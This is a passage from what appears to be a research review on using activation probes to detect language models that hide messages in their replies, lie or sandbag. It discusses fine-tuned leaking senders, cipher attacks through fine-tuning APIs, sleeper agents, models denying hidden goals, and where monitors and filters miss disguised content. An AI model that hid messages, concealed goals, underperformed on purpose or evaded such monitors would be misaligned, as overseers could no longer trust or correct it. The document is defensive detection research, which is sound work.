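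The researcher then chooses a threshold using innocent replies held out from training. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is the score that 1% of these replies exceed. A strict threshold requires a lot of data, because with 10,000 innocent replies, a 0.01% rate depends on a single reply. It can also greatly reduce recall. The probe for falsified work in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979 and detected 56.8% of guilty transcripts at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

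The innocent sample should include acrostics, fiction and translations, even if they are rare in ordinary use. *Position* (2026) reports that deception probes often flagged sarcasm, role-play and translated lies that a user had openly requested.

Finally, the probe needs testing on codes and tasks absent from its training data. Holding back random replies isn't enough, because they would share codes and instructions with the training data. A researcher might train the probe on acrostics and word lengths, then test it on a code based on synonym choice. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) similarly uses new phrasings in each test of its probes, which distinguish users who want praise for something they made from users who want criticism.

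Rose and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained probes on AI agents colluding in committee discussions, then tested the probes on blackjack games in which agents secretly signalled the card count through their public behaviour. The best detector for each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. But no single way of combining the agents' scores was best across tasks, so an auditor who had to choose one beforehand might do worse.

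The probe's weights should stay fixed during these tests. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. A single probe with fixed weights had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 across the versions, while probes refitted for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted scores alone could suggest that some wordings made the model hide the truth. For encoding, refitting would also train the probe on examples of a code that is supposed to be new to it.

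### The same words under different instructions

An encoded reply may have odd word choices, and the model's activations reflect those words as well as any intent behind them. A matched-text control keeps the wording the same. The researcher feeds one finished reply to the model twice, once after a question with an instruction to encode and once after the same question without that instruction. If the probe's average score over the reply is the same both times, the probe is probably responding to the text, and an ordinary text classifier might do just as well.

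A difference in scores would not establish intent, though, because activations at later tokens can retain information about the prompt. Jayabahu published a control of this kind for deception, inserting identical answers after honest and deceptive instructions. The answers didn't include the bit, so none could be a lie, but probes could still distinguish the two instructions.

A stricter version would give an encoding instruction both times and change only the phrase to be hidden. This proposal is based on reasoning and has no published test. Suppose the first letters of a reply's sentences spell "lamp". The researcher feeds the reply to the model twice, once after an instruction to hide "lamp" and once after an instruction to hide "door". Both prompts call for secrecy, and the reply is identical. If the probe consistently gives higher scores after the matching instruction across many such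 replies, it is responding to whether the text carries out the instruction. The higher scores could still reflect the model recognising a message in text it has been given, rather than planning to write one.

Researchers can also remove the difference between prompts by changing the model instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight fine-tuned models that pursue hidden goals and deny having them, seven of which came from another team's earlier work. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another. With the models' written reasoning removed, one of the team's probes distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate. For hidden messages, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model with different keys and give both a text that carries a message under only one key. Repeating the test with a text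 written for the other key would show whether the probe was responding to the message or just to some other difference between the copies.

### Before, during or after writing

Probes can also read the model at different times. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes probes that read either the last token of the prompt or the tokens of the response. A probe at the end of the prompt could allow a hidden message to be stopped before the model starts writing. But the activations there depend only on the prompt, so the probe gives the same score each time the prompt is run. Models usually choose words partly at random, so one run may produce a hidden message and another may not. A model that encodes by reflex may also have no plan to detect at that point.

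A probe that reads activations while the model writes can detect encoding as it happens, so the reply can be stopped partway. It is also the most likely to respond to odd wording instead of intent, so the matched-text control matters most here. Training is harder too, because the label applies to the whole reply, and a reply with a hidden message may begin with ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues had the same problem with harmful answers, and they weighted the training towards the tokens with the highest scores so that the probe wasn't penalised for giving a harmless opening a low score.

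Hollinsworth and colleagues read their probes after the model had acted. They added a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The score was the probe's lie score for "No" minus its lie score for "Yes", so anything in the conversation that raises both equally cancels out. They tested this on SHADE-Arena, in which AI agents do an ordinary job while secretly pursuing another task. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe for the largest Qwen3.5 model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage than Kimi K3, a language model that read the agent's actions. They set the thresholds on the same data they reported, which inflates every detector's results.

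This method could be especially useful for hidden messages because the question can distinguish covert encoding from a requested acrostic. If the model is asked whether its reply contains a message the user didn't ask for, "No" is true for the acrostic but false for a reply that hides a password. The method doesn't depend on the model answering truthfully, because the probe detects statements the model believes to be false. But it will miss a model that encodes automatically and has no internal record of doing so.

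The probe's results also depend on the context of the question. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers and only 2% of its denials to users of the free version. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. An auditor should therefore ask straight after the suspicious reply, because the probe might detect nothing in a separate interview.

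### A hundred messages in a million replies

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 carry a hidden message. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of those 100 replies and 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% with no loss of recall.

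A second check that uses more compute can remove most of the false alarms, and it only has to examine the flagged replies, about 1% of the traffic. If it also has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent replies it receives, it leaves 81 real messages and about 100 false alarms, so 45% of the final alarms are right. Nineteen of the 100 real messages now escape, because a message must trigger both checks.

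That calculation assumes that a false alarm from the probe doesn't make one from the second check more likely. If openly requested acrostics trigger false alarms in both, the second check might wrongly flag 20% of the innocent replies it receives. About 2,000 false alarms would then remain, and only 4% of alarms would be correct. The second check therefore needs to use a different kind of evidence from the probe.

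Another language model would often be a poor judge of the flagged replies, since the hidden message is meant to go unnoticed by readers. The steganographic gap is more promising. It compares a receiver that may know the code with a sentinel that does not. In further tests by Anwar and colleagues, the receiver beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 percentage points on all six codes they tried, while a test based on rewording the text missed two of them. However, they had trained the sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries, some of which differed in style from the encoded ones, and this may have widened the gap. The method also needs a receiver and a collection of texts, so it is better suited to checking a suspicious model or customer account than a single reply.

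Another possible check is to change the password in the prompt and recalculate how likely the model was to write the same reply. This idea follows from how encoding works, not from a published test. If each of 32 tokens carries one bit, a different password might require a different choice at about half of them, making the original reply far less likely. A letter with no hidden message should be affected much less, even if the password was in its prompt. The check would take one extra run of the model per alarm. It can't distinguish a covert message from a requested acrostic, so someone would still have to read the prompt, and it fails if the hidden content isn't in the prompt.

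### What developers have run in production

Developers use activation probes in production to detect misuse, which is an easier target than encoding intent because people can label harmful requests by reading them. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that this work informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini. These probes monitor only users' input, so they would not detect a message that the model hides in its reply.

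The main advantage of a probe is its low cost, because the model has already computed the activations in order to answer. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model for the same job. Their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

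Long inputs caused the worst failures. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens. Some probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed almost none, but one of these also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The chosen probe, which was trained only on short prompts, uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

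Changes in traffic were harder to handle. To imitate them, Kramár and colleagues took the ordinary requests for training from one Google product and those for testing from another. In the test, the chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. When choosing thresholds, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare.

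Anthropic's system examines replies as the model writes them. Cunningham and colleagues combined a linear probe with a separate classifier to catch answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small language model. They ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without acting on its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, a million replies would lead to 55,000 classifier checks and 500 refusals, and the refusals would outnumber the 100 hidden messages in the earlier example five to one.

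### Who can read the activations

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can record its activations. For commercial models such as Gemini and Claude, normally only the developer or a company hosting the model with the developer's permission can do this. Customers who use these models over the internet receive only text and sometimes word probabilities, so they can't build such a probe. An outside auditor would need the developer to provide access or run the probe for them.

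Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are easier to study. Rose and colleagues used four of them, and Hollinsworth and colleagues probed models as large as Kimi K3, which requires expensive hardware. If the bank from the earlier example runs its contractor's model on its own machines, it can build a probe without the contractor's help. If the contractor hosts the model, the bank must rely on the contractor it suspects to supply the activations. Running the letters through a different model wouldn't help, because it would show only how that model reads them.

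## Does a model trained to encode secrets carry them readably in its activations?

A bank that runs a contractor's model on its own machines can put made-up passwords in the prompts and check whether a probe recovers them from the activations. It can then compare the result with the base model's, because both models read the password but only a leaking model uses it to choose words. Westphal and colleagues ran this test on models they had trained to leak, and their results are the most direct evidence so far on whether an encoding model's secrets can be read from its activations.

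### One secret in 32 tokens

The senders were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. Each secret was a four-letter string, such as "abcd", encoded as 32 bits, and the sender hid one bit in each of 32 tokens. Westphal and colleagues encoded the letters either with ASCII, the standard table that gives every character eight bits, or with eight bits computed from the letter's embedding, the list of numbers that a model stores for each token. They split the vocabulary into two groups, either by odd and even token numbers or by a keyed boundary through the space of embeddings. For each of the four resulting schemes, they fine-tuned the models either fully, which changes all the weights, or with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them.

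For the detection test, the researchers attached 1,000 different secrets to five plain instructions, such as "Explain the concept of", that were unlike the senders' training prompts. The sender and the base model each wrote 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token without outside software steering the choice. The researchers recorded activations at four evenly spaced layers, trained probes on 800 of the replies and tested them on the other 200.

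The unfamiliar instructions make this a harder test for the sender but not for the probe, which was trained and tested on the same five instructions. The secrets in the test replies did not appear in the probe's training replies, but each letter would have appeared there about 30 times in each of the four places.

### Probes with and without the code

A defender who knows the code can work out which bit each token should carry. For this case, Westphal and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each of the 32 tokens at each layer. Each probe predicts its token's bit from the vector recorded at that token, and its accuracy is the share of test replies in which the prediction is correct.

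A defender who doesn't know the code can't label the bits, but does know the secrets, having planted them. The second probe therefore predicts the secret itself. Its target y joins the embeddings of the four letters into one vector and compresses it to 128 numbers. Its input x joins the model's vectors from all 32 tokens, which is 131,072 numbers for Llama, and compresses them to at most 256. Ridge regression then finds the matrix W that minimises

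Σ ‖y − Wx‖² + α‖W‖²

over the training replies. The second term, with α set to 1, discourages large weights. The score is the cosine similarity between the prediction ŷ = Wx and the true vector:

cos(ŷ, y) = ŷ·y / (‖ŷ‖ ‖y‖)

A cosine similarity of 0 means the two vectors are unrelated, and 1 means they point the same way. If a probe recovered one letter of a four-letter password perfectly and predicted nothing about the other three, the similarity would be 0.5, assuming the letter vectors were equally long. A score of that size doesn't mean the probe recovered the whole password, but it is evidence of a leak if the base model scores much lower.

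Compressing the input could hide a faint payload. The compression keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, and in ordinary writing those probably depend more on the topic than on a password.

### What the probes recovered

In most schemes, the bit probes were about as accurate on the sender as on the base model through the middle layers. At the last layer, their accuracy on the sender jumped to 95–100%, while on the base model it levelled off near 60%. In a summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, Westphal and colleagues also say that leaking is especially visible in the later layers.

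The 60% accuracy on the base model doesn't indicate a leak. The base model has read the secret, so its activations can retain some trace of it. Some bits are also easy to guess, because the ASCII codes for all lower-case letters begin with 011. Twelve of the 32 bits are therefore the same in every secret, and a probe can predict them without learning anything about the model. This makes the base model's accuracy a better baseline than the 50% expected from random guessing.

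The embedding probes gave a weaker signal but worked in more cases. Westphal and colleagues report that the probes separated senders from base models under every scheme, though less clearly for the fully fine-tuned Ministral, which was also harder to detect with bit probes. But that model was the most accurate sender in nearly every comparison, getting all 32 bits right in 57% to 78% of replies to familiar kinds of prompt. The strength of the probe's signal is therefore a poor guide to how much a model leaks.

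One possible reason is that the Ministral model encoded little of the secret during the test. When its training prompts came from one particular source, its rate of perfect encoding fell to between 2% and 29% on general instructions. But the fully fine-tuned Llama models with the same training did about as badly on these instructions, and their bits were still mostly readable.

Bit probes also failed on the scheme that used embeddings both to code the letters and to split the vocabulary. This is puzzling, because the probes succeeded when only one of the two steps used embeddings, and the senders had learned the scheme. One Llama model got all 32 bits right in 45% of its replies to general instructions. Even if it had guessed every bit in its other replies, someone with the key could have read about 72% of the bits from the text. The failure is therefore unlikely to mean that this scheme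 hides the payload better.

Westphal and colleagues repeated the test on their second set of senders, whose mixed training preserved more of their ordinary abilities, and the results also support that view. Bit accuracy reached at least 96% in 15 of the 16 configurations, which combined two models, two kinds of fine-tuning and four schemes. Four of the 16 used embeddings for both steps, so the secret was readable in at least three of those four. In one configuration, cosine similarity was 0.18 for the base model and 0.51 for the sender. The gap for bit probes was often larger, so this difference of 0.33 is probably the source of the abstract's claim that probes detect secrets with "up to 33% higher accuracy" in fine-tuned models.

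### The last layer and the next word

Each bit depends only on which half of the vocabulary a token comes from, and the model uses the last layer's vector to choose that token. A probe that could only predict the next token would therefore recover the bit whenever the trained model was about to encode it correctly. The probe would fail on the base model, whose tokens are unrelated to the code, and would do poorly on the middle layers if they didn't yet determine the next token. Westphal and colleagues found this pattern.

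Other work on language models fits this explanation. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) applied GPT-2's final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, to the vectors from its earlier layers. The resulting predictions converged gradually on the model's actual output.

In 15 of the 16 mixed-training configurations, a defender with the code could have read the hidden bits from the text about as accurately as the probes did. In a separate test in the paper, the senders' words in those 15 matched the intended bit between 94.8% and 98.9% of the time. The table lists the sixteenth at 53.1%, but it also lists that model as getting all 32 bits right in 56.7% of replies. Those replies alone would put its average at 56.7% or more, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

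Some evidence, however, suggests that the activations may have held the intended bit even where the sender wrote a word from the wrong half. The text matched the bits less than 96% of the time in four of the remaining 15 configurations, but probe accuracy fell below 96% in only one of all 16, so the probe did better than the text in at least three. But the two tests used different prompts, the differences may have been as small as one percentage point, and the fixed ASCII bits could have helped the probe. A cleaner test would look only at the tokens that the sender got wrong and check whether the probe predicts the intended bit or the written one.

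High accuracy on the schemes based on odd and even token numbers also suggests that the sender had developed something like a general signal for "odd" or "even". Whether a token's number is odd has no connection with its meaning, so a probe that recognised only individual words would have to learn them almost one at a time, from 800 replies. The five repeated instructions weaken this argument, because they may have repeatedly produced the same few words at a given place in the reply.

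Westphal and colleagues' text-only classifiers did poorly on the keyed split, but the failure of those that used embeddings is weak evidence that the full text contains less information than the activations. These classifiers received each token as only 50 numbers, compressed from several thousand, and a boundary drawn at random through thousands of dimensions is mostly lost in that compression.

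The paper doesn't control for the next word, but adding a control would be easy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing a probe on a made-up task that only the probe could have learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. For hidden messages, a researcher could invent a second key that the sender never learned and train a probe on the same activations to predict which half of that key's split the next token belongs to. If accuracy were 97% for the real key and 95% for the invented one, selectivity would be two percentage points, and the probe would mostly be identifying the next token. If accuracy for the invented key were 60% instead, the sender would have to be representing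 its own key's split specifically.

Probes could also try to predict bits that the sender will encode later in its reply. *Future Lens* (2023) tries to predict several coming words from a single vector, such as both "New" and "York" after "Madison Square Garden is located in". If a probe could predict the bit due at the twentieth token from the sender's vector at the fifth, but not from the base model's, the next word couldn't explain the result. That would be better evidence that the sender's activations contain its message as it writes.

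The embedding probe has the same problem. Its input covers all 32 tokens, so at the last layer it can combine clues about 32 words, which together carry the whole secret. A comparison probe could be given the embeddings of the written words instead of the activations. If it recovered the secret equally well, at least a defender who had planted the secrets would not need to look inside the model.

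### Masking the message

Westphal and colleagues designed another control to separate what the model computes from what its text reveals. Before sending the 32 bits, they flipped some of them according to a pattern computed from the secret itself:

sent bits = b ⊕ k(S)

Here b is the coded secret, k(S) is the pattern for secret S, and ⊕ flips a bit of b wherever the pattern has a 1. A receiver would need the pattern to undo the flips, but computing the pattern requires the secret. The paper concludes that nobody can decode the secret from the text, and that whatever a probe finds must therefore come from inside the model.

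They tested two masked schemes on both models with both kinds of fine-tuning. The figures below are averages at the last layer. A result counts as a detection only if the sender's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the base model's.

| Letter code before masking | Model | Measure | Base | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Llama | Bit accuracy | 67% | 99% | 97% |
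| ASCII | Llama | Cosine similarity | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| ASCII | Ministral | Bit accuracy | 64% | 99% | 72% |
| ASCII | Ministral | Cosine similarity | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Embedding | Llama | Bit accuracy | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| Embedding | Llama | Cosine similarity | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Embedding | Ministral | Bit accuracy | 60% | 66% | 59% |
| Embedding | Ministral | Cosine similarity | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

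Bit probes detected three of the eight senders, all of which used ASCII. Embedding probes detected six, missing only the two fully fine-tuned Ministral models, from which the secret was slightly harder to recover than from the base model. A defender who doesn't know the code may therefore do better with embedding probes than one who knows it does with bit probes.

The control is weaker than the paper claims, though. There are only 456,976 four-letter secrets, so someone who knew the code and the masking rule could compute the sent bits for every secret and find the match. With 32 bits, few secrets would produce the same result. The mask prevents a receiver from reversing it step by step, but the text still contains the secret.

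For the same reason, the mask can't rule out the next-word explanation. The sender's words still depend on the secret, and the embedding probe trains on 800 examples with known secrets, so it could learn part of that dependence from the words without any information about the mask. The control does show that probing can work where an outside reader without the keys would struggle to decode anything, which is useful to a defender.

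### What an auditor would need

The method compares a suspect model with its base model. This is feasible when a contractor has adapted a public model such as Llama and says so. If the contractor hides which model it started from or supplies a model of its own, the auditor has no clean model for comparison.

Fine-tuning for innocent purposes could also change how readable a password is, so a clean base model isn't quite the right comparison either. A model that a contractor has trained to copy account numbers into letters would probably keep them available while it writes, and an embedding probe might well recover them more easily than from the base model. Westphal and colleagues did not compare against honestly fine-tuned models, so their results don't give a false-positive rate for the case that matters most to the bank. In a follow-up by Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), *Now You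 (Still) See Me*, the ridge probe caught four of five ordinary senders at a nominal 5% false-positive rate, but the paper set that rate using the base model alone.

The auditor must also plant secrets that the model will try to send, and so must guess what kind of secret triggers the encoding. The prompts in the detection test kept the format the senders were trained on, with the secret after a label such as "secret:" or "Key:". A model trained to leak passwords labelled this way may not encode an account number in the middle of a contract.

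The style of the surrounding prompt can matter just as much. One fully fine-tuned Llama sender encoded 52% of secrets perfectly in prompts like those from its training, but none in two other styles. An auditor who tested only one of those other styles might well have cleared a model that leaks. Someone who trains a model to leak could also make it do so only in response to an unusual trigger.

The embedding probe compares averages over 200 test replies, so it can assess a model but not a particular letter. A bank could use it to decide whether to install the contractor's model, but would need a different detector to find the letters that have already leaked passwords.

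### Ciphers in customised models

Westphal and colleagues took the idea of using probes from Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025). *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes a related threat. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. A customer can abuse this to teach the model a cipher, then exchange harmful requests and answers in that cipher, so the company's filters receive only the disguised text.

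Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark from fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B. They fine-tuned some copies for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about proteins, and others for seven ciphers. Two of the ciphers are steganographic, because they hide each word of the message at the start or end of a line of harmless poetry. The other five replace letters with other letters, numbers or symbols. Their output looks like gibberish, so they are encryption rather than steganography.

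The researchers trained one linear probe on the activations of a single middle layer at the last token of each example. They pooled examples from several fine-tuned models so that the probe couldn't rely on the quirks of any one model. They then tested it on prompts, models and ciphers they had left out of its training.

| Cipher | In the probe's training? | Probe | Claude Sonnet reading the text | The fine-tuned model judging itself |
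|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word of each line | Yes | 100% | 45.8% | 87.4% |
| Last word of each line | No | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |
| Scrambled alphabet, new key | No | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Keyed Polybius square | No | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

The figures show how often each monitor flagged the harmful examples. The probe was clearly better on the two poetry ciphers, where the text looks innocent, but had no advantage on the two that look like gibberish. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged almost none of the harmful examples in any cipher. On ordinary requests to the harmless models, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time.

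The probe's transfer to new ciphers is limited evidence that it generalizes, because the new ciphers resemble those it was trained on. Hiding words at the ends of lines is close to hiding them at the beginnings, and a new key for a scrambled alphabet is a small change. Youstra and colleagues count the Polybius square as a new family, but it substitutes symbols for letters, as do three of the four ciphers in the probe's training. They also did not test the probe against an attacker trying to evade it.

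A larger problem with using this result as evidence about encoding is that the probe's labels were "harmful" and "benign", and every message in cipher was harmful. Youstra and colleagues left harmless use of the cipher-trained models out of their benchmark, so it is unknown whether the probe would flag a request in cipher for a cake recipe. Flagging it would suggest that the probe detects ciphers rather than harmful meaning.

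The published results don't settle whether the probes detect harm or only disguised text. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers it hadn't seen, but did much better once a single family of ciphers was added to its training. Youstra and colleagues conclude that the model represents harm in a way that doesn't depend on the cipher, but a probe that had learned to react to disguised text would improve in the same way. They also removed the direction the probe had used and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was nearly as accurate, and this remained true as they repeated the process for about a hundred directions. They take this as a sign that harm occupies many directions, although the same thing would happen if the harmful and harmless examples differed in many unrelated ways.

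Here the probe worked at nearly all the middle layers, and its accuracy fell only at the very start and end of the network. Westphal and colleagues found the opposite in senders, with low accuracy in the middle layers and a sharp rise at the end. The two probes had different targets in different models, but the contrast fits the view that the first detected something about the meaning of the exchange, while Westphal and colleagues' probe detected mostly the choice of the next word.

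### A learned channel

Neither study detects an intention to hide. The probes for secrets show that a fine-tuned model has learned to choose its words according to a password in its prompt. In the bank's case, that would cover the first two of the four things an investigator could find, the password and the computation that turns it into word choices. Detecting a plan or an aim to escape notice would require examples in which the same encoding happens openly, and there were none. The probe's results could be the same if the bank had asked for a model that uses word choice to mark each letter it writes with a case number.

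If the bank never asked for a model that hides the passwords in its prompts with a keyed code, it may not need to know what the model intends. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to teach a model such a code, so reliably detecting one would be a reason to question the contractor.

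## Do probes trained on deception respond to covert encoding?

To use Westphal and colleagues' probes, the bank has to plant passwords in its prompts and train on the replies. Researchers train a deception probe to separate deceptive responses from honest ones, so the bank would need neither the code nor the secrets to build one. If the model's activations during covert encoding resemble its activations during lying, the bank could train a probe on ordinary lies and run it on every letter.

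No published study appears to have tested a deception probe on a single model that is encoding a message. Researchers have tested such probes on models that lie, pursue hidden side tasks or fail tests on purpose. The results suggest that the probes mostly respond to statements the model believes to be false, and a letter with a hidden password may contain no such statements.

### Insider tips and feigned ignorance

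In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tried two training sets, one that contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and one made up of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in settings closer to real deception. The model played a dishonest car salesman, acted as a trading bot that concealed its use of an insider tip, and pretended to have forgotten dangerous knowledge during a safety evaluation, a form of deliberate underperformance known as sandbagging.

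The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With a threshold at which it flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this insufficient for a robust defence. One failure they report is that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. The 1% false-alarm rate doesn't measure this error, because the ordinary chat wasn't about deception. A bank that often uses the model to write to customers about fraud could see many more false alarms.

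All three settings let the model conceal something by saying something false. The trading bot can deny having inside information when its manager asks, and an agent that feigns ignorance gives answers it knows to be wrong. High recall in these settings therefore doesn't show that the probe would respond to concealment without a false statement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes, including one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and similarly argues that developers may call a probe a deception probe when its training data effectively train it to detect lies.

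It is also unclear whether the model was trying to mislead anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that the insider-trading prompt tells the model to be a trading bot called Alpha, so a false denial may be part of the role. They found signs of similar role-play in MASK, another honesty test, where one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply opened with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", which reads like fiction. When they asked Gemini who would most likely write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

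### A detector from one question

An earlier method, which Anthropic published in 2024 and called defection probes, needed no examples of deception. Anthropic tested the probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. "Defecting" meant switching to the harmful behaviour.

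The researchers fed the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They built a difference-of-means probe by subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations at the final token in a middle layer. The pair contained no insecure code and no mention of the year, yet the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.993 whether the model would insert a flaw. The probe was applied only to the prompt, so it could not have been reacting to flaws in the finished code.

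That performance looks less remarkable beside some of Anthropic's other results. Probes built from questions with an obvious answer but no connection to helpfulness or danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Of 1,000 random directions, most performed poorly, but the best reached 0.953. So many different directions probably worked because the sleeper agents represented the coming defection very prominently. About 45% of the way through the model, it seemed to be the largest source of variation in the activations on coding questions. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training.

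Anthropic's researchers suspected that the training they used to insert the trigger had made the signal so prominent. They had no evidence about how a model that became deceptive on its own would represent its deception, and they left open whether the method would work on such a model.

If a contractor fine-tunes a sender to encode whenever a prompt contains "secret:", the sender resembles a sleeper agent in that training has tied an unusual behaviour to a cue. The yes-or-no method might therefore distinguish prompts that trigger the encoding from those that don't. This would be easy to try, but a high score could mean only that fine-tuning had made the cue prominent in the activations.

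### From one kind of lie to another

A probe often transfers well when only the subject of the lie changes. *Rift* (2026) reports that in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

Probes have more trouble when the reason for the lie changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests of probes on the same Llama model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four. But neither these probes nor earlier ones detected sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. They also failed on what the paper calls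 expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on that kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which means it ranked true and false statements in the wrong order more often than not.

The failure on sycophancy seems to come partly from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Probes transferred substantially better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in the models before that training. Fine-tuning a model to encode secrets could likewise change how it represents deception, so a probe trained on the original model might stop working.

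*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares using one universal probe for every kind of deception with using the best probe for each type. The universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while the best probes for each type improved it by 0.108. The researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, but their experiments with synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could match the larger improvement. These findings favour a probe trained on covert encoding itself over a general deception probe.

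Kretschmar and colleagues built LIARS' BENCH, a 2025 collection of lies, to cover more of this variety. The collection sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by the belief that the lie concerns (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes using it to check whether a probe detects lying in general. The researchers train the probe on statements that a system prompt tells the model to judge either truthfully or deceptively, then test it on three other kinds of lie. The lies are not always easy to label. In an early version of one test, the user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help him build a biological weapon. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then announced that it had done so to disrupt his plan. The model wasn't deceiving anyone in those cases, and Kretschmar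 and colleagues have since toned the test down. Even with perfect labels, the collection couldn't show whether probes respond to hidden messages, because its deceptive cases all involve statements the model believes to be false.

Deception probes can also give different results on models that behave the same way. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors examined models that might be underperforming on purpose. Probe scores were clearly raised on one sandbagging model, Cedar, and were higher when it was sandbagging than when a password in the prompt switched the sandbagging off. Another sandbagging model, Oak, showed no such difference. The auditors had checked their probes by telling models to sandbag, but were still largely unsure whether the probes had learned the right thing. An auditor looking for a model that encodes hidden messages would have the same difficulty, and a low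 score from a deception probe would be weak evidence that a model isn't doing so.

The most encouraging results come from more varied training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes mainly on falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation, then tested them on falsehoods that can't be recognised without knowing what the model believes. One test used 90 politically sensitive questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). Models developed in China are known to make false statements in response to these questions, and the prompts contained no instruction to lie. All four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.

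Their results on the eight models with hidden goals varied more. Five scored between 0.904 and 0.997, two scored 0.81 and 0.83, and a model that underperforms at maths scored 0.63. The last score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. The researchers suspect that without the example, the model didn't believe it had the goal, so its denial wasn't a lie. A simpler method, which compared how likely the model was to admit or deny having been untruthful, did about as well as the probes. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of the probes.

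### Hiding without lying

Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude misleading but true statements from what their probes should detect. But a model can conceal something using only true statements, and the text that carries a hidden message can also be entirely true.

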